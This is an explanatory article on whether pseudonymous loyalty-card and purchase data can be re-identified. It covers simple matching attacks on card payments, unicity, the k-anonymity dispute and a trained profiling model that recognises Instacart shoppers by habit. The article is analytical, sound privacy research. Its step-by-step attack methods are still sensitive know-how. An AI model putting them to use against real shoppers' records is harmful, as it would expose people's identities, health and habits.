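# Machine learning and the anonymity of shopper data

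## What an anonymous loyalty account hides and what it records

A loyalty card is a card or app that customers show at a shop's till in return for discounts or points. The shop files each purchase under the card's number, building up a history of what one person or household has bought over the years. The schemes reach most shoppers in some countries. *Comparing supermarket loyalty card data with traditional diet survey data* (Green, Watson and colleagues, 2020) reports that 65% of people in the UK have at least one supermarket card. In Finland, the retailer S Group says it has registered purchases from 88% of households, a figure cited in *Characterization and Correction of Bias Due to Nonparticipation* (Vuorinen, Erkkola and colleagues, 2020).

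Many purchase histories carry a code or an invented name in place of the shopper's real name, and shoppers and companies often call them anonymous. Machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, may help someone work out whose history it is. It may also predict things about the shopper without using a name. But much of the risk is older than machine learning. Anyone who has access to the file and knows what a neighbour bought last Tuesday can search for that purchase. Separating the old risk from the new one requires knowing what the records contain, who can see them and what those people already know.

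### What a loyalty record holds

Skatova and Boyd (2024), in *A protocol for linking participants’ retailer ‘loyalty card’ records*, describe the data that the big British chains keep. They wrote the protocol for a long-running study of families around Bristol, which planned to add shopping histories to its health records with the participants' consent. They sort the contents of a loyalty record into three categories:

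- customer details: name, email and home address, phone numbers, date of birth, gender and the number of people in the household;
- a summary of each visit: the exact time, the shop and its address, the total, the discounts and the means of payment;
- the items: the name, quantity and price of every product, much as on a till receipt.

The recorded items can include painkillers and other health products, and sometimes prescriptions. The record shows whether the customer paid by cash or card, but Skatova and Boyd note that it leaves out bank and card account details. The retailer may still hold those elsewhere. Shoppers can see most of this by requesting a copy of their data. The University of Bristol's *Clubcard Data Instructions* explain how to do this with Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain. The copy lists the time, place and total of every trip, along with every product bought.

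An invented account shows what a false name changes. Ruth Hale joins a supermarket's scheme as "Jane Brown", with a made-up birthday and a new email address. Two weeks later her record contains these visits:

| Time | Shop and payment | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March 2026, 08:12 | Station Road, debit card | gluten-free bread, oat milk, cat food |
| Thursday 5 March 2026, 18:47 | Station Road, cash | gluten-free pasta, red wine, ibuprofen |
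| Saturday 14 March 2026, 10:05 | Retail park, debit card | gluten-free bread, cat food, birthday candles |

The customer details in the table are false, but every time, place and product is true, and the card number links the three visits. Skatova and Boyd warn that real customers may also leave out details or give false ones, and they ask participants for the name on the card account, "which could be a pseudonym".

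The record also has gaps. Suhag, Burgess and Skatova (2025), in *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance*, point out that it shows what people buy but not what they consume, and that it misses purchases made in other shops or without the card. Several people may also share one account, as S Group allows within a household, so the cat food in Ruth's record might be her flatmate's.

### Three uses of the word "anonymous"

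People call accounts like Ruth's anonymous. Some shops have gone further and offered a card with no name. Albert Heijn, a Dutch supermarket chain, did so after the Dutch privacy regulator objected in 1998 that customers had to register personally to get discounts, according to a press article that the campaign group Privacy First translated.

People also use "anonymous" to describe an extract, which is a copy of many customers' histories from which the retailer has removed the names. Under the Bristol protocol, researchers send the retailer each participant's card number, the name on the account and a project code. The retailer finds the account, copies its full history, removes the direct identifiers and returns the history under the project code. One row might read "participant 20417, 2 March, 08:12, Station Road, gluten-free bread".

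*Tesco Grocery 1.0, a large-scale dataset of grocery purchases in London* (Aiello, Quercia and colleagues, 2020) draws on about 420 million food items that 1.6 million cardholders bought in 2015. It gives averages for each census area, such as the calories and fat in the typical product that residents bought. The smallest areas have about 1,800 residents on average. The published figures contain no individual histories, so nobody can use them to follow a single shopper from one week to the next.

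A false-name account and a coded extract are both *pseudonymous records*, filed under a code or false name that stays the same over time, so one person's purchases remain linked. *Anonymised data* must meet a stricter standard, taken from European law, under which nobody can any longer identify the people in them by means reasonably likely to be used. In *Anonymization*, a review of the research, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) report that practitioners have often assumed that removing names is enough for anonymity, and call this incorrect. The Bristol study's data managers instead treat the coded histories as potentially identifiable when they arrive, encrypt the shops' names and locations, and check whether products sold only in certain regions could identify someone.

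Company policies draw the line between pseudonymised and anonymous data less firmly. Tesco's *Privacy and cookies policy* (2026) describes pseudonymised data as personal data with the name or email address replaced by a reference number. It says data become anonymous once Tesco removes "enough" personal data, but doesn't specify how much is enough. Nectar's *Privacy Policy*, which covers the loyalty scheme of the Sainsbury's supermarket group, treats data as pseudonymised rather than anonymous if a separately held key can lead back to the person. This rule is sensible for staff who handle the key, but it doesn't account for attackers who don't need one. Somebody who saw Ruth at the till can look for her purchases in the extract whether or not a key still exists.

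Researchers also use "anonymous" loosely. Aiello and colleagues write that Tesco keeps purchases "anonymously linked" to a Clubcard number, but a record tied to a lasting number is pseudonymous. Green and colleagues describe the data they received, yearly purchase totals with the cardholders' age and sex, as "fully anonymised". That label could describe a file with one row for each cardholder or one for each group of cardholders, and the risk differs considerably between the two.

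Totals are safer than individual records, but they aren't automatically anonymous. If a shop publishes the total spending of all 40 cardholders in a village, and then the total without the village's one pharmacist, anyone can subtract to find what the pharmacist spent. Gadotti and colleagues describe more elaborate attacks that combine many published figures, sometimes to rebuild the original records. *Differential privacy*, the main formal defence against such attacks, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what an organisation publishes.

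### Who is looking, and what they already know

The **retailer** sees the most because it holds the customer details, the purchases and any key that connects a code to an account. Tesco may keep purchase information for up to seven years after a transaction. It also adds outside information, including the electoral register and a data company's estimates of customers' age, affluence and children. A false name gives little protection from the retailer, which may also see a phone number or payment card that leads to the real one. For many purposes, the retailer doesn't need the customer's real name. It can send "Jane Brown" a voucher for gluten-free biscuits without knowing that her real name is Ruth.

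A **company that receives the data** sees less of the record, but it has information of its own. Nectar tells its members that it may give brands pseudonymised account information and transactions, which a brand with a customer list or online shop could compare with its own records. Shopper Thoughts, a consumer survey panel, says in its *Privacy Notice* that it matches people's survey answers to their shopping at Tesco and may pass the resulting insights to clients in aggregated, anonymised, pseudonymised or identifiable form. Other recipients get much less. Tesco says it uses shopping habits to target adverts on television platforms without giving those platforms names, card numbers or purchases.

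An **outsider with a leaked or published file** can combine its contents with personal knowledge, social media or a second file. Sometimes the file already identifies people. *Lessons from a massive data leak*, by Estonia's information system authority (RIA), describes how intruders broke into the customer database of an Estonian pharmacy and pet-shop group and took purchase data together with nearly 700,000 national identification codes. Two breaches that came to light in late 2026 show a less direct risk. *Loblaw says March data breach affected about two million Canadians* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the Canadian grocer began notifying about two million customers that a leak may have exposed names, loyalty card numbers and some order details. *Data breach at Woolworths may be Australia's biggest ever* (Cluley, 2026) reports that hackers took names and card numbers from a database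 covering up to 14 million members. If another file of purchases uses the card number as its code, anyone who holds both files can match names to purchase histories with an ordinary spreadsheet. A code made for a single project, like the one in the Bristol protocol, prevents that particular match.

In 2013, the Dutch consumers' association found that anyone who entered an Albert Heijn card number on the chain's website or app could download three months of the owner's purchases. Receipts showed all but two digits of the number, and the association said those two were easy to work out. According to DutchNews.nl's *Albert Heijn under fire over bonus card privacy* (2013), a person needed only a receipt left in a trolley to get the owner's purchase history.

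### Three questions about a record

People who ask whether a purchase history is anonymous may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same file.

Re-identification is tying a record to a person. An observer who works out that participant 20417 is Ruth Hale can then see everything else in her history, including purchases the observer didn't know about.

An observer may be able to link two records without knowing whose they are. Suppose Ruth stops using the Jane Brown card and opens a new account under another false name. If an observer recognises that both cards belong to the same shopper, they can join two short histories into a longer one. If her real name is later attached to either card, it applies to both.

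Buying gluten-free bread every week suggests that someone in the household has coeliac disease. *Attribute inference* means predicting a trait such as age or illness from a record, with or without the person's name. Researchers often score it with the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Some links between purchases and traits are far less obvious. Suhag and colleagues cite a study in which people with ovarian cancer had bought more pain and indigestion remedies in the months before their diagnosis. This difference between groups doesn't show that a model could pick out individual patients, because many people buy indigestion tablets for other reasons.

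Giving every customer a new code each month would make it harder to re-identify customers and link their records, but someone could still infer an illness from a month of purchases. Conversely, an observer might correctly identify the customer behind a record that contains only milk and newspapers, and learn very little.

### Matching and profiling

To link a name to a record, an observer needs *auxiliary information*, which is something known about the target from another source. For example, a colleague might have stood behind Ruth in the queue on 2 March, or her flatmate might have last year's grocery orders in a shared email account. Each of these two kinds of knowledge requires a different method.

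The colleague can mount a *matching attack*, which uses facts about events recorded in the dataset. The colleague searches for a purchase of cat food and oat milk at Station Road shortly after eight that Monday, and if only one record fits, it is probably Ruth's. Looser versions score each record by how well it fits and give more weight to rare items, so the search can still work if the colleague has the wrong time or forgets a product. Gadotti and colleagues note that the exact version requires the attacker to know that the target is in the file. Otherwise the one record that fits could belong to a stranger who bought the same things.

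Matching works because few people's histories coincide for long. *Unicity* measures this as the share of people in a dataset whom a given number of known points singles out, where a point could be one purchase at one time and place. Gadotti and colleagues report that four points singled out 95% of people in a set of location histories for 1.5 million. One traditional defence is *k-anonymity*, which requires each record to look the same as at least k−1 others on the attributes an attacker might know. If k is 5, at least four other records must look the same as Ruth's on those attributes. The attributes are hard to choose for shopping data because somebody might have seen any item in the basket, and Gadotti and colleagues observe that there may be no way to establish in advance which one.

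The flatmate's old orders contain none of the purchases in the 2026 file, so there are no purchases to match. But they do show habits, such as buying gluten-free bread and cat food, and perhaps making Saturday trips. A *profiling attack* re-identifies a person by comparing habits in the dataset with habits in auxiliary information from a different period. In *Expanding the attack surface*, Tournier and de Montjoye (2022) argue that this lets attackers use much more information, because they no longer have to know what the target did around the times the file covers. Habits do change, however. The experiments also compared only phone locations with phone locations and groceries with groceries, so they did not test whether an attacker could start from, say, social media posts.

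### How to tell what machine learning adds

A trained model may have a high success rate for reasons other than machine learning. The data may be so distinctive that almost any method would work, or the researchers may have given the model richer auxiliary information than earlier attackers had. The fair test is to run a simpler method on the same data with the same auxiliary information, and to credit machine learning only with the difference in success rates.

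Tournier and de Montjoye trained a model on phone location data to learn which parts of a person's routine best distinguish that person from others. It correctly identified people among half a million 79% of the time. They also rebuilt six earlier methods and ran them on the same data. The better ones summarise each person's movements as a histogram and compare the histograms with a fixed formula. The best of the six scored 13.6 percentage points lower, at about 65%, so most of the exposure existed without the trained model. On these data, learning added more when the researchers protected the records by blurring the locations. With an average blur of two kilometres, the trained model still identified 59% of people, while the best older method identified about 32%.

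The same test applies to predicting traits. A model that predicts coeliac disease from a year of groceries should be able to outperform a simple rule that flags anyone who regularly buys gluten-free bread.

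## Card payments of 1.1 million people: identification by simple matching

*Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), a widely reported study in *Science* by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, Laura Radaelli and colleagues, measured matching attacks on three months of credit card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data came from a bank that wished to stay unnamed, in a country identified only as a member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. The study used no machine learning, only a simple search that any database can run, so its success rate is a baseline for judging what a trained model adds on similar data.

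The file held no names or account numbers. Each payment record included the day, the shop, the price and a code for the customer. Such a file is pseudonymous, although the researchers call it "simply anonymized".

### How the search works

The attacker starts with a few facts about one person. In the paper's example the target is Scott, and the attacker knows that he went to a bakery on 23 September and to a restaurant on 24 September. The search then runs as follows:

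1. Find every code with a payment at that bakery on 23 September.
2. Keep only the codes that also have a payment at that restaurant on 24 September.
3. Count the codes that remain. If there is only one, take it to be Scott's.

In the example, one code remains, so the attacker can read the rest of Scott's record, including the shoes and groceries he paid for on 23 September and how much he spent. If several codes remain, the search has failed by the paper's standard, even if it cut 1.1 million candidates to a handful.

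The researchers simulated the search to measure how often it would succeed. They drew some points at random from a customer's record, where a point is one shop on one day, and counted the records in the file that contained all of them. The file's unicity is the percentage of customers for whom that count is one.

### Four purchases, or ten blurred ones

Four randomly chosen purchases were enough to single out 90% of customers, and seven were enough for every record tested. Knowing the approximate price of each purchase raised unicity, the share of customers singled out, by an average of 22%. The price ranges were wide, so an attacker would know only that a payment of $15.13 fell between $5 and $16. Most of the gain must come when the attacker knows fewer than four purchases, because four already single out all but one customer in ten without prices.

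The researchers then reduced the detail in the file to test whether this would protect people. They merged neighbouring shops into groups of up to 350 and dates into windows of up to 15 days. At the coarsest setting, 10,000 shops become about 29 areas and three months become about six windows. Most searches using four purchases then failed, but an attacker could compensate by collecting more purchases.

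| What the attacker knows about each purchase | Purchases known | Customers singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shop and day | 4 | about 90% |
| Group of 350 shops, 15-day window, rough price | 4 | under 15% |
| Group of 350 shops, 15-day window, rough price | 10 | over 80% |

A colleague in a queue is unlikely to know ten of Ruth Hale's purchases, but a company with its own sales records could easily know more than ten.

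Women and people with high incomes were easier to single out. Four exact points singled out 93% of women and 89% of men. By income, they singled out 93% of high earners, 91% of medium earners and 88% of low earners. In a statistical model, the odds of being singled out were about 1.2 times as high for women as for men, and about 1.7 times as high for high earners as for low earners. The researchers did not establish why, but they found that the way customers divided their visits among shops best distinguished the groups.

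Unicity is an average, so it doesn't show this kind of variation. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) applies the measure to logs of students' learning activity and reports that four time points were enough to single out 91.3% of the students in one dataset. It warns that some students face a higher risk than the average suggests, so even a dataset with low unicity may need strong protection.

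### Why a few purchases go so far

The effects of known purchases multiply, because each one rules out a fraction of the people who match the others. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates. Twenty bits reduce 1.1 million people to about one, because 2 to the 20th power is 1,048,576. If four independent purchases contribute equally, each has to supply about five bits, which means ruling out 31 of every 32 remaining people.

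Five bits per point is slightly too few for reliable identification, because on average about one stranger will fit all four points by chance. If strangers fit independently of one another, the chance that none does is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number who fit. Raising that chance to 90% requires a λ of about 0.1, which takes a little over 23 bits in total, or just under six per point.

A typical card payment could supply far more information than that. If the average customer made 30 payments in the three months, there would be 33 million payments spread over 10,000 shops and about 90 days, or roughly 37 per shop per day. Knowing one payment would then narrow 1.1 million people to about 37, a gain of nearly 15 bits, and two payments should be more than enough to identify someone.

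Real points are less efficient. The researchers note that a random draw from someone's record tends to pick a place where many payments are made, and a visit to a busy supermarket rules out fewer people. The points also aren't independent. Two customers of the same bakery probably live near each other and use the same supermarket, so the supermarket visit adds less once the attacker knows about the bakery. An attacker who can choose the points may need fewer than four by picking odd purchases in unusual places.

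In other data, the share of people identified can rise steeply with each extra point. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), a study of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan, one known place and time singled out about 13% of people, and two singled out about 97%.

Given these figures, a trained model could add little when the attacker already knows exact purchases from the file. Simple matching on four purchases identifies about nine in ten customers, so a model could at most identify the remaining tenth. It could add more when the attacker knows a person's habits but none of the purchases in the file.

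### Unique in the file or unique in the country

The bank's customers were only some of the country's cardholders. Scott may be the only customer in the file who visited both the bakery and the restaurant, but someone with another bank's card may have made the same two visits. Statisticians call a person *sample unique* if nobody else in the file matches the known details, and *population unique* if nobody else in the whole population does. Everyone in the file who is population unique is also sample unique, but the reverse is not always true. In *Assessing data intrusion threats*, a 2015 letter to *Science*, Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues argue that the card-payment study ignored this difference and so probably overstated the risk substantially.

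Khaled El Emam, who co-wrote the letter, quantified the objection in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He assumed that the 1.1 million people were a 5% sample of a population of 22 million adults, and he simulated such a population. He concluded that 90% of the sample could be unique even if less than 1% of the population was.

This result depends heavily on how he built the population. Everyone in it who was not unique had exactly one double, a person with identical transactions. A double had only a 5% chance of also being in the sample, so 95% of the sampled people with a double looked unique. Even if nobody in the population were unique, 95% of the people in the sample would still seem to be.

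Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested the rule on phone location records in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). Two points singled out 86% of people in a file of 200,000. El Emam's method predicts a fall to 30% in a file of a million, but the measured figure was about 70%. The researchers also proved that his method always returns the lowest estimate the sample allows.

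A less extreme calculation assumes that strangers match Scott by chance and that the bank's customers resemble everyone else. To be unique among 22 million people, he must have no match in any of 20 groups of 1.1 million. If every customer had the same 90% chance of having no match in each group, about 12% would be unique in the country, since 0.9 to the power of 20 is about 0.12. The true share would be higher if some customers are much more distinctive than others, because the distinctive ones tend to have no match in any group. So the objection seriously weakens the 90% figure, but El Emam's figure of less than 1% looks far too low.

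Extra points also restore much of the lost ability to identify people. Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate from a model that four phone locations would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. Their mathematical lower bound for four locations is 22%, but it rises to 87% with a fifth. They expect other detailed records of behaviour to follow the same pattern, although they measured only phone data.

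All this matters less if the attacker knows the target is in the file. Someone who has seen Scott's bank card can ignore every other bank's customers, and the 90% then applies. De Montjoye and his co-author Alex Pentland made a similar point in a reply printed with the letter, rejecting the assumption that an attacker cannot know who banks where. Loyalty card membership is even easier to discover. A colleague who watches Ruth scan her card knows that the retailer holds her purchases. A match is in doubt again only if the retailer shares a sample, say one customer in ten, and the colleague can't tell whether Ruth is in it.

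A trained model can help the attacker judge whether a match is right, which simple matching cannot do. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, trained a statistical model on 1% samples of several populations to predict whether a given record was unique in the whole population. On American census data, when the model estimated the chance of uniqueness at above 95%, it was wrong about 5% of the time. The records held details such as date of birth, location and marital status, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on shopping data.

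### Where the name comes from

De Montjoye's team did not attach a name to any record. Barth-Jones and colleagues object that the team nevertheless describes people as "reidentified" and does not show how an intruder would get reliable facts about a named shopper. El Emam makes the same complaint in *Is it safe to anonymize data?* (2015), where he also declares a financial interest in a company that develops anonymisation software for the health sector.

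The data scientist Luk Arbuckle doubts that many people could supply the four points. "I barely remember what purchases I made last week", he writes in *Let's be reasonable about data privacy* (2015). He adds that an attacker would need to know not only that Scott visited the bakery but also that he paid by card.

This is a fair description of a nosy acquaintance, but not of a company. In their reply to the letter, de Montjoye and Pentland describe a bank that shares its customers' coded payments with a retailer for analysis. The retailer has loyalty records, and each card purchase in its own shops is a known point in the bank's file. By matching the two, it could see what a customer spends elsewhere.

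Ruth's invented account shows how this might work. She paid cash on one of her three visits, so that visit isn't in the bank's file, and a search that required it would find no match. But the loyalty record shows how she paid, so the retailer can leave that visit out. Within a few months it would have ten card purchases, with exact times and totals. Because they would all come from one chain, they would be less varied than the random points in the experiment, but they would be far more precise than the blurred ones. A match would attach the name "Jane Brown" to the bank's record of Ruth's spending.

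El Emam also argues that a bank would not normally publish such a file. It would share the data under a contract and with security controls, which considerably reduce the overall risk by making an attempt at identification less likely or harder to carry out. An analyst who ignores the contract and has access to both files can still run the same search with the same success.

### Coarsening done properly

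Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) repeat these objections in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a comment that *Science* first printed in March 2016, and add that de Montjoye's team blurred the card data badly. The team used ranges fixed in advance and applied them to each column separately. Because fixed ranges aren't adjusted for where the customers are, a 15-day window at a group of village shops might contain one customer, while the same window in the capital contains thousands. Blurring each column separately also means that a combination of values can still single someone out. Many people may have shopped in the village, many may have shopped in early March and many may have spent between $5 and $16, but perhaps only one person did all three.

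K-anonymity is meant to prevent an attacker from identifying a person by combining attributes. Specialists call the attributes that an attacker might know *quasi-identifiers*, because none of them identifies a person on its own but several together might. The data owner sorts records with similar quasi-identifiers into groups of at least k and replaces the values in each group with a range that covers them all.

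For example, three payments on Mill Lane might be $4 at the bakery on 3 March, $6 at the café on 4 March and $9 at the florist on 6 March. With k set to 3, all three become "Mill Lane, 3–6 March, $4–9". Somebody who knows about the café visit finds three records that fit and has a one in three chance of picking the right one. In general, the chance is at most one in k. Records that already match enough others can stay unchanged, so the method may preserve more detail than applying the same ranges to every record.

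Sánchez and colleagues wanted to try this on the card payments, but de Montjoye's team could not share them for contractual and privacy reasons. Sánchez's team instead used 3,985,166 records of patients discharged from Californian hospitals in 2009. The state had already hidden some details of unusual patients, so they replaced these with synthetic values that followed the published distribution of the hidden ones. They assumed that an attacker might know nine attributes: the hospital, the quarter of admission, the length of stay, and the patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity, postal code and county.

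Before any protection, almost 75% of the records were unique on those nine attributes. K-anonymity left none unique, but with fixed ranges, 51 records remained unique even when the team split every attribute into just two halves. Grouping records in pairs also distorted the data less than the safest fixed ranges in the main comparison, which each covered an eighth of an attribute's span.

A well-known gap in k-anonymity is that an attacker may not need to find a person's exact record to learn something sensitive about them. In a small example from Sánchez and colleagues, all three patients in one group have cancer, so anyone who can place a neighbour in that group learns the diagnosis. Extensions of k-anonymity address this, for instance by requiring each group to have roughly the same mix of diagnoses as the whole file.

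Another weakness is that an attacker can sometimes partly reverse the blurring if the data owner has blurred each record as little as possible by a known set of rules. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) acknowledge this in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, but say that owners rarely blur data this way in practice. They nevertheless suggest defining k-anonymity by its result, so that a method counts only if an intruder who knows how it works still has at most a one in k chance of linking a record correctly.

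### From hospital stays to shopping histories

In their *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* (2016), De Montjoye and Pentland object that the hospital test is a textbook example and that its data bear "no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets", meaning data with many attributes per person. They are right about this, and the hospital result does not carry over to long purchase histories.

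The main reason is that the hospital file has no patient codes. A patient admitted three times appears as three unrelated records, and an attacker can use at most nine facts against each. In the comment's *Supplementary Materials* (2015), Sánchez and colleagues accept that a code linking a patient's admissions would increase the risk, and they call it very rash to allow such links in a sensitive release. A loyalty extract has such a code, which researchers want so that they can follow the same shopper over time.

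A retailer could remove the code and release each shopping trip as a separate record. K-anonymity might then work much as it did for the hospital stays, at least if each record gave only the shop, day and total. But nobody could use the file to study how a household's diet changed after a diagnosis or a price rise.

If the retailer keeps the code, Ruth's lookalikes have to match her whole history. If she makes 100 shopping trips in a year and k is 5, four other people are very unlikely to have gone to the same shops on the same 100 days. The retailer would have to widen the ranges until her record revealed little more than that she shopped somewhere in the region most weeks. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, who still defend k-anonymity, accept that the data become less useful as the owner masks more attributes. Rocher and colleagues describe k-anonymity as hard to achieve in modern data with many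 attributes.

The *Supplementary Materials* mention a variant for linked transactions, called k^m-anonymity, which Sánchez and colleagues did not test on the hospital records. It assumes that an attacker knows at most m transactions, and requires every combination of up to m transactions to appear in at least k records. This is less strict than making whole histories identical, but still hard to achieve. Ruth's 100 trips contain about 3.9 million different sets of four, and each set would have to occur in at least k customers' histories. The method also gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows more than m transactions. A retailer comparing its own sales with a bank's file may know dozens of a customer's purchases, and in the card experiment, knowing ten transactions instead of four made a large difference.

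Household purchase panels have the same problem, because they record what the same families buy over months or years. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) cites research suggesting that people underestimate the risk in marketing datasets because these follow the same consumers over time.

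## Instacart baskets: recognising a shopper by habit

Simple matching works only with purchases that appear in the file, so someone who knows only what a customer bought last year can't use it to find that customer in this year's records. Tournier and de Montjoye, who trained a model to recognise phone users by their routines, ran the same kind of test on orders from Instacart, an American online grocery service. They gave the model part of a customer's order history and had it search for that customer among 85,000 people in records from a different period. The model's first choice was right 65% of the time, compared with once in 85,000 attempts for a random guess.

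### Old receipts become useful

If someone orders groceries every two weeks, an observer has few chances to see an order that is also in the file. Tournier and de Montjoye note that critics have cited this difficulty to question whether matching poses much practical risk to records of everyday behaviour.

A profiling attack avoids this difficulty for companies and thieves as well as for someone like Ruth Hale's flatmate, who has her old orders. A company that once received named sales records could compare them with a coded extract it receives later. Leaks also stay dangerous for longer, because thieves who took named purchases from a pharmacy chain one year might recognise the same customers in the next year's coded file, whatever codes it uses.

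Old information becomes less useful as habits change. Tournier and de Montjoye measured this loss on their phone data by leaving a gap between the two periods. Each extra week reduced the success rate by about 0.93 percentage points, so a nine-week gap would lower it from 79% to about 71%. They call this decline slow, but at the same pace, the model would identify only about 30% of people after a year. The experiment did not cover a gap that long, and grocery habits may change at a different rate from travel habits.

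### What the file records

Instacart made the data public in 2017. *The Instacart Online Grocery Shopping Dataset 2017 Data Descriptions* (GitHub user jeremystan, 2017) lists 3.4 million orders by 206,000 customers, with about 50,000 products in 134 aisles. Each order has a customer code, a list of products, the day of the week, the hour and the number of days since the customer's previous order. It also has a sequence number, so a researcher can split each customer's history into an earlier and a later part.

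The listed fields include no calendar date, price or shop. Somebody who knows that Ruth placed an order on 2 March can't look up that date, which makes the search used in the card-payment study much harder. Leaving out these fields does little to hide her habits, because the data still includes her orders for gluten-free bread and cat food.

Tournier and de Montjoye took the roughly 100,000 customers who had placed at least ten orders and profiled them by what they typically bought. They say the data includes product quantities, but the dataset's published description has no quantity field, so their counts probably show how often a customer ordered a product, not how many packs they bought.

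Grocery shopping is repetitive enough for such profiles to carry over from one period to another. *Modeling Personalized Item Frequency Information for Next-basket Recommendation* (2020) reports that about 57% of the items in an Instacart customer's next basket had appeared in their earlier ones. *Are We Really Achieving Better Beyond-Accuracy Performance in Next Basket Recommendation?* (2024) reports 60% for its own sample of Instacart customers.

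Repetition alone doesn't identify anyone, because many people buy milk every week. In the 2020 study, the earlier baskets of similar customers contained 83% of the items in a customer's next basket. Only about 6.5% of the items were in the customer's own history but missing from the baskets of similar customers. That share depends on how many similar customers the researchers pooled, but these items should be the most useful for telling one shopper from another. Tournier and de Montjoye similarly contrast their model, which learns what is peculiar to each customer, with recommender systems, which suggest products by learning what customers have in common.

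### From baskets to distances

The model turns each history into a profile of one or more histograms. Each histogram lists shares, such as the share of a customer's items that came from each aisle. It drops the details of individual orders and keeps the pattern likely to recur.

The model compares two histograms using *entropy*, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. A customer who buys everything from one aisle has an entropy of 0. An even split between two aisles gives 1 bit, and an even split among four gives 2 bits.

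Let X be a histogram from the attacker's information and Y the corresponding histogram from a record in the file. The model mixes the two and calculates how much the mixing increases the entropy:

d = H(ΛX + (1−Λ)Y) − [ΛH(X) + (1−Λ)H(Y)]

Λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions of the mixture. If X and Y are identical, mixing them changes nothing and d is 0. If they have no aisles in common, the mixture is much more spread out than either, and d reaches its maximum of 1 bit when Λ = ½.

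Suppose the flatmate's old order confirmations show that half of Ruth's items were bread and half were pet food. The file contains two candidates, A and B, and Λ is ½.

| Histogram | Bread | Pet food | Wine | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's known history | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Record A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 bits |
| Record B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Equal mix of Ruth and A | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.41 bits |
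| Equal mix of Ruth and B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 bits |

Ruth's history and record A have an average entropy of 1.25 bits, and their mixture has an entropy of 1.41 bits, so the distance between them is about 0.16 bits. For record B, the average is 1 bit and the mixture has 1.5, so the distance is 0.5 bits. Record A is closer to Ruth's history, even though its owner has started buying wine.

With Λ at ½, the formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure and one of the older methods in the researchers' phone comparison. Other values of Λ weight the two histories unequally. This may help when one history is much longer than the other, as in the phone experiment, where the attacker had five weeks of data and the file covered ten.

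### Learning which habits count

A profile can contain several histograms, and some reveal more than others. The model therefore gives each histogram its own Λ and a weight, Ω, and adds up the weighted distances.

An invented example shows how the weights can change which record best matches a shopper. Each profile contains one histogram of aisles and one of individual products. Ruth's true record is 0.16 bits from her known history on aisles and 0.45 on products. A stranger's record is 0.06 bits away on aisles, because many people divide their shopping in a similar way, and 0.50 on products. With equal weights, the stranger's record is closer, with a total distance of 0.56 against 0.61 for Ruth's. If aisles count for only a fifth as much as products, Ruth's record is closer, at 0.48 against 0.51.

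The researchers set these numbers by *contrastive training*, in which a model learns from pairs that belong together and pairs that don't. The training goes as follows:

1. Split the history of each customer in a training group into two periods.
2. Measure the distance from the customer's first period to their own second period, and to the closest second period that belongs to someone else.
3. Where the other person is closer, adjust Ω and Λ to reduce the customer's own distance relative to the other person's.
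4. Where the customer is already closer, try to widen the lead. A separate setting controls how much these cases count.

An attacker can train a model to recognise shoppers by habit without knowing their names, because the customer codes in a pseudonymous file show which purchases belong to the same customer.

The model learns only two numbers for each histogram, and the same numbers apply to everyone, so it can be trained on one group of people and used to attack another. In the phone experiment, Tournier and de Montjoye trained it on 10,000 people and tested it on half a million others. They suggest that deep learning, which uses models with far more adjustable numbers, could eventually replace these simple profiles, but they are unsure how well it would work on sparse data.

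### Knowing when to trust a match

After training, the model ranks every record in the file by its distance from the attacker's information. There is always a closest record, even if the target isn't in the file, so the attacker needs a way to tell a good match from a bad one.

The model uses the gap between the closest and second-closest records. For records A and B, the gap is 0.50 − 0.16 = 0.34 bits. If the file also contained a record at 0.17, the gap would be only 0.01 bits, and the attacker would have little reason to prefer record A.

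The researchers turned the gap into a probability by again splitting histories from the file into two periods, running the search and checking how often matches with a given gap were right. The resulting score separates correct matches from wrong ones well. On the groceries, a correct match had a 0.94 chance of scoring higher than a wrong one (the AUC). About 4.2% of matches with a stated confidence above 95% were wrong.

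That error rate applies only to matches that pass the threshold. The model identifies about 65% of shoppers correctly overall, so matches this reliable can cover at most 68% of shoppers (0.652 divided by 0.958). An attacker who wants to identify as many people as possible can ignore the doubtful matches, but an attacker looking only for Ruth may find that her match is one of them.

These results assume that the target is in the file. If only half of the targets were in it, an attacker who always accepted the closest record would be right only about 33% of the time. Tournier and de Montjoye therefore have the attacker estimate the chance that the target is present, for example from the retailer's market share. When they calibrate the score, they remove true matches at random to reflect that estimate. With estimates of 90%, 75% and 50%, the error rate among high-confidence grocery matches stayed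 between 4.1% and 4.3%.

The attacker in this test always had the right estimate of the chance that Ruth was in the file. An attacker who greatly overestimated that chance would set the threshold too low and accept too many wrong matches.

### Why phones did better

The model had more success with phone locations, although it had to search through almost six times as many people.

| | Grocery orders | Phone locations |
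|---|---|---|
| People in the file | 85,000 | 500,000 |
| Average data points per person per week | 0.52 | 50.70 |
| Target ranked first | 65% | 79% |
| Target in the top 10 | 74% | 93% |
| Target in the top 50 | 80% | 97.5% |
| AUC of the confidence score | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Wrong matches above 95% confidence | 4.2% | about 4.8% |

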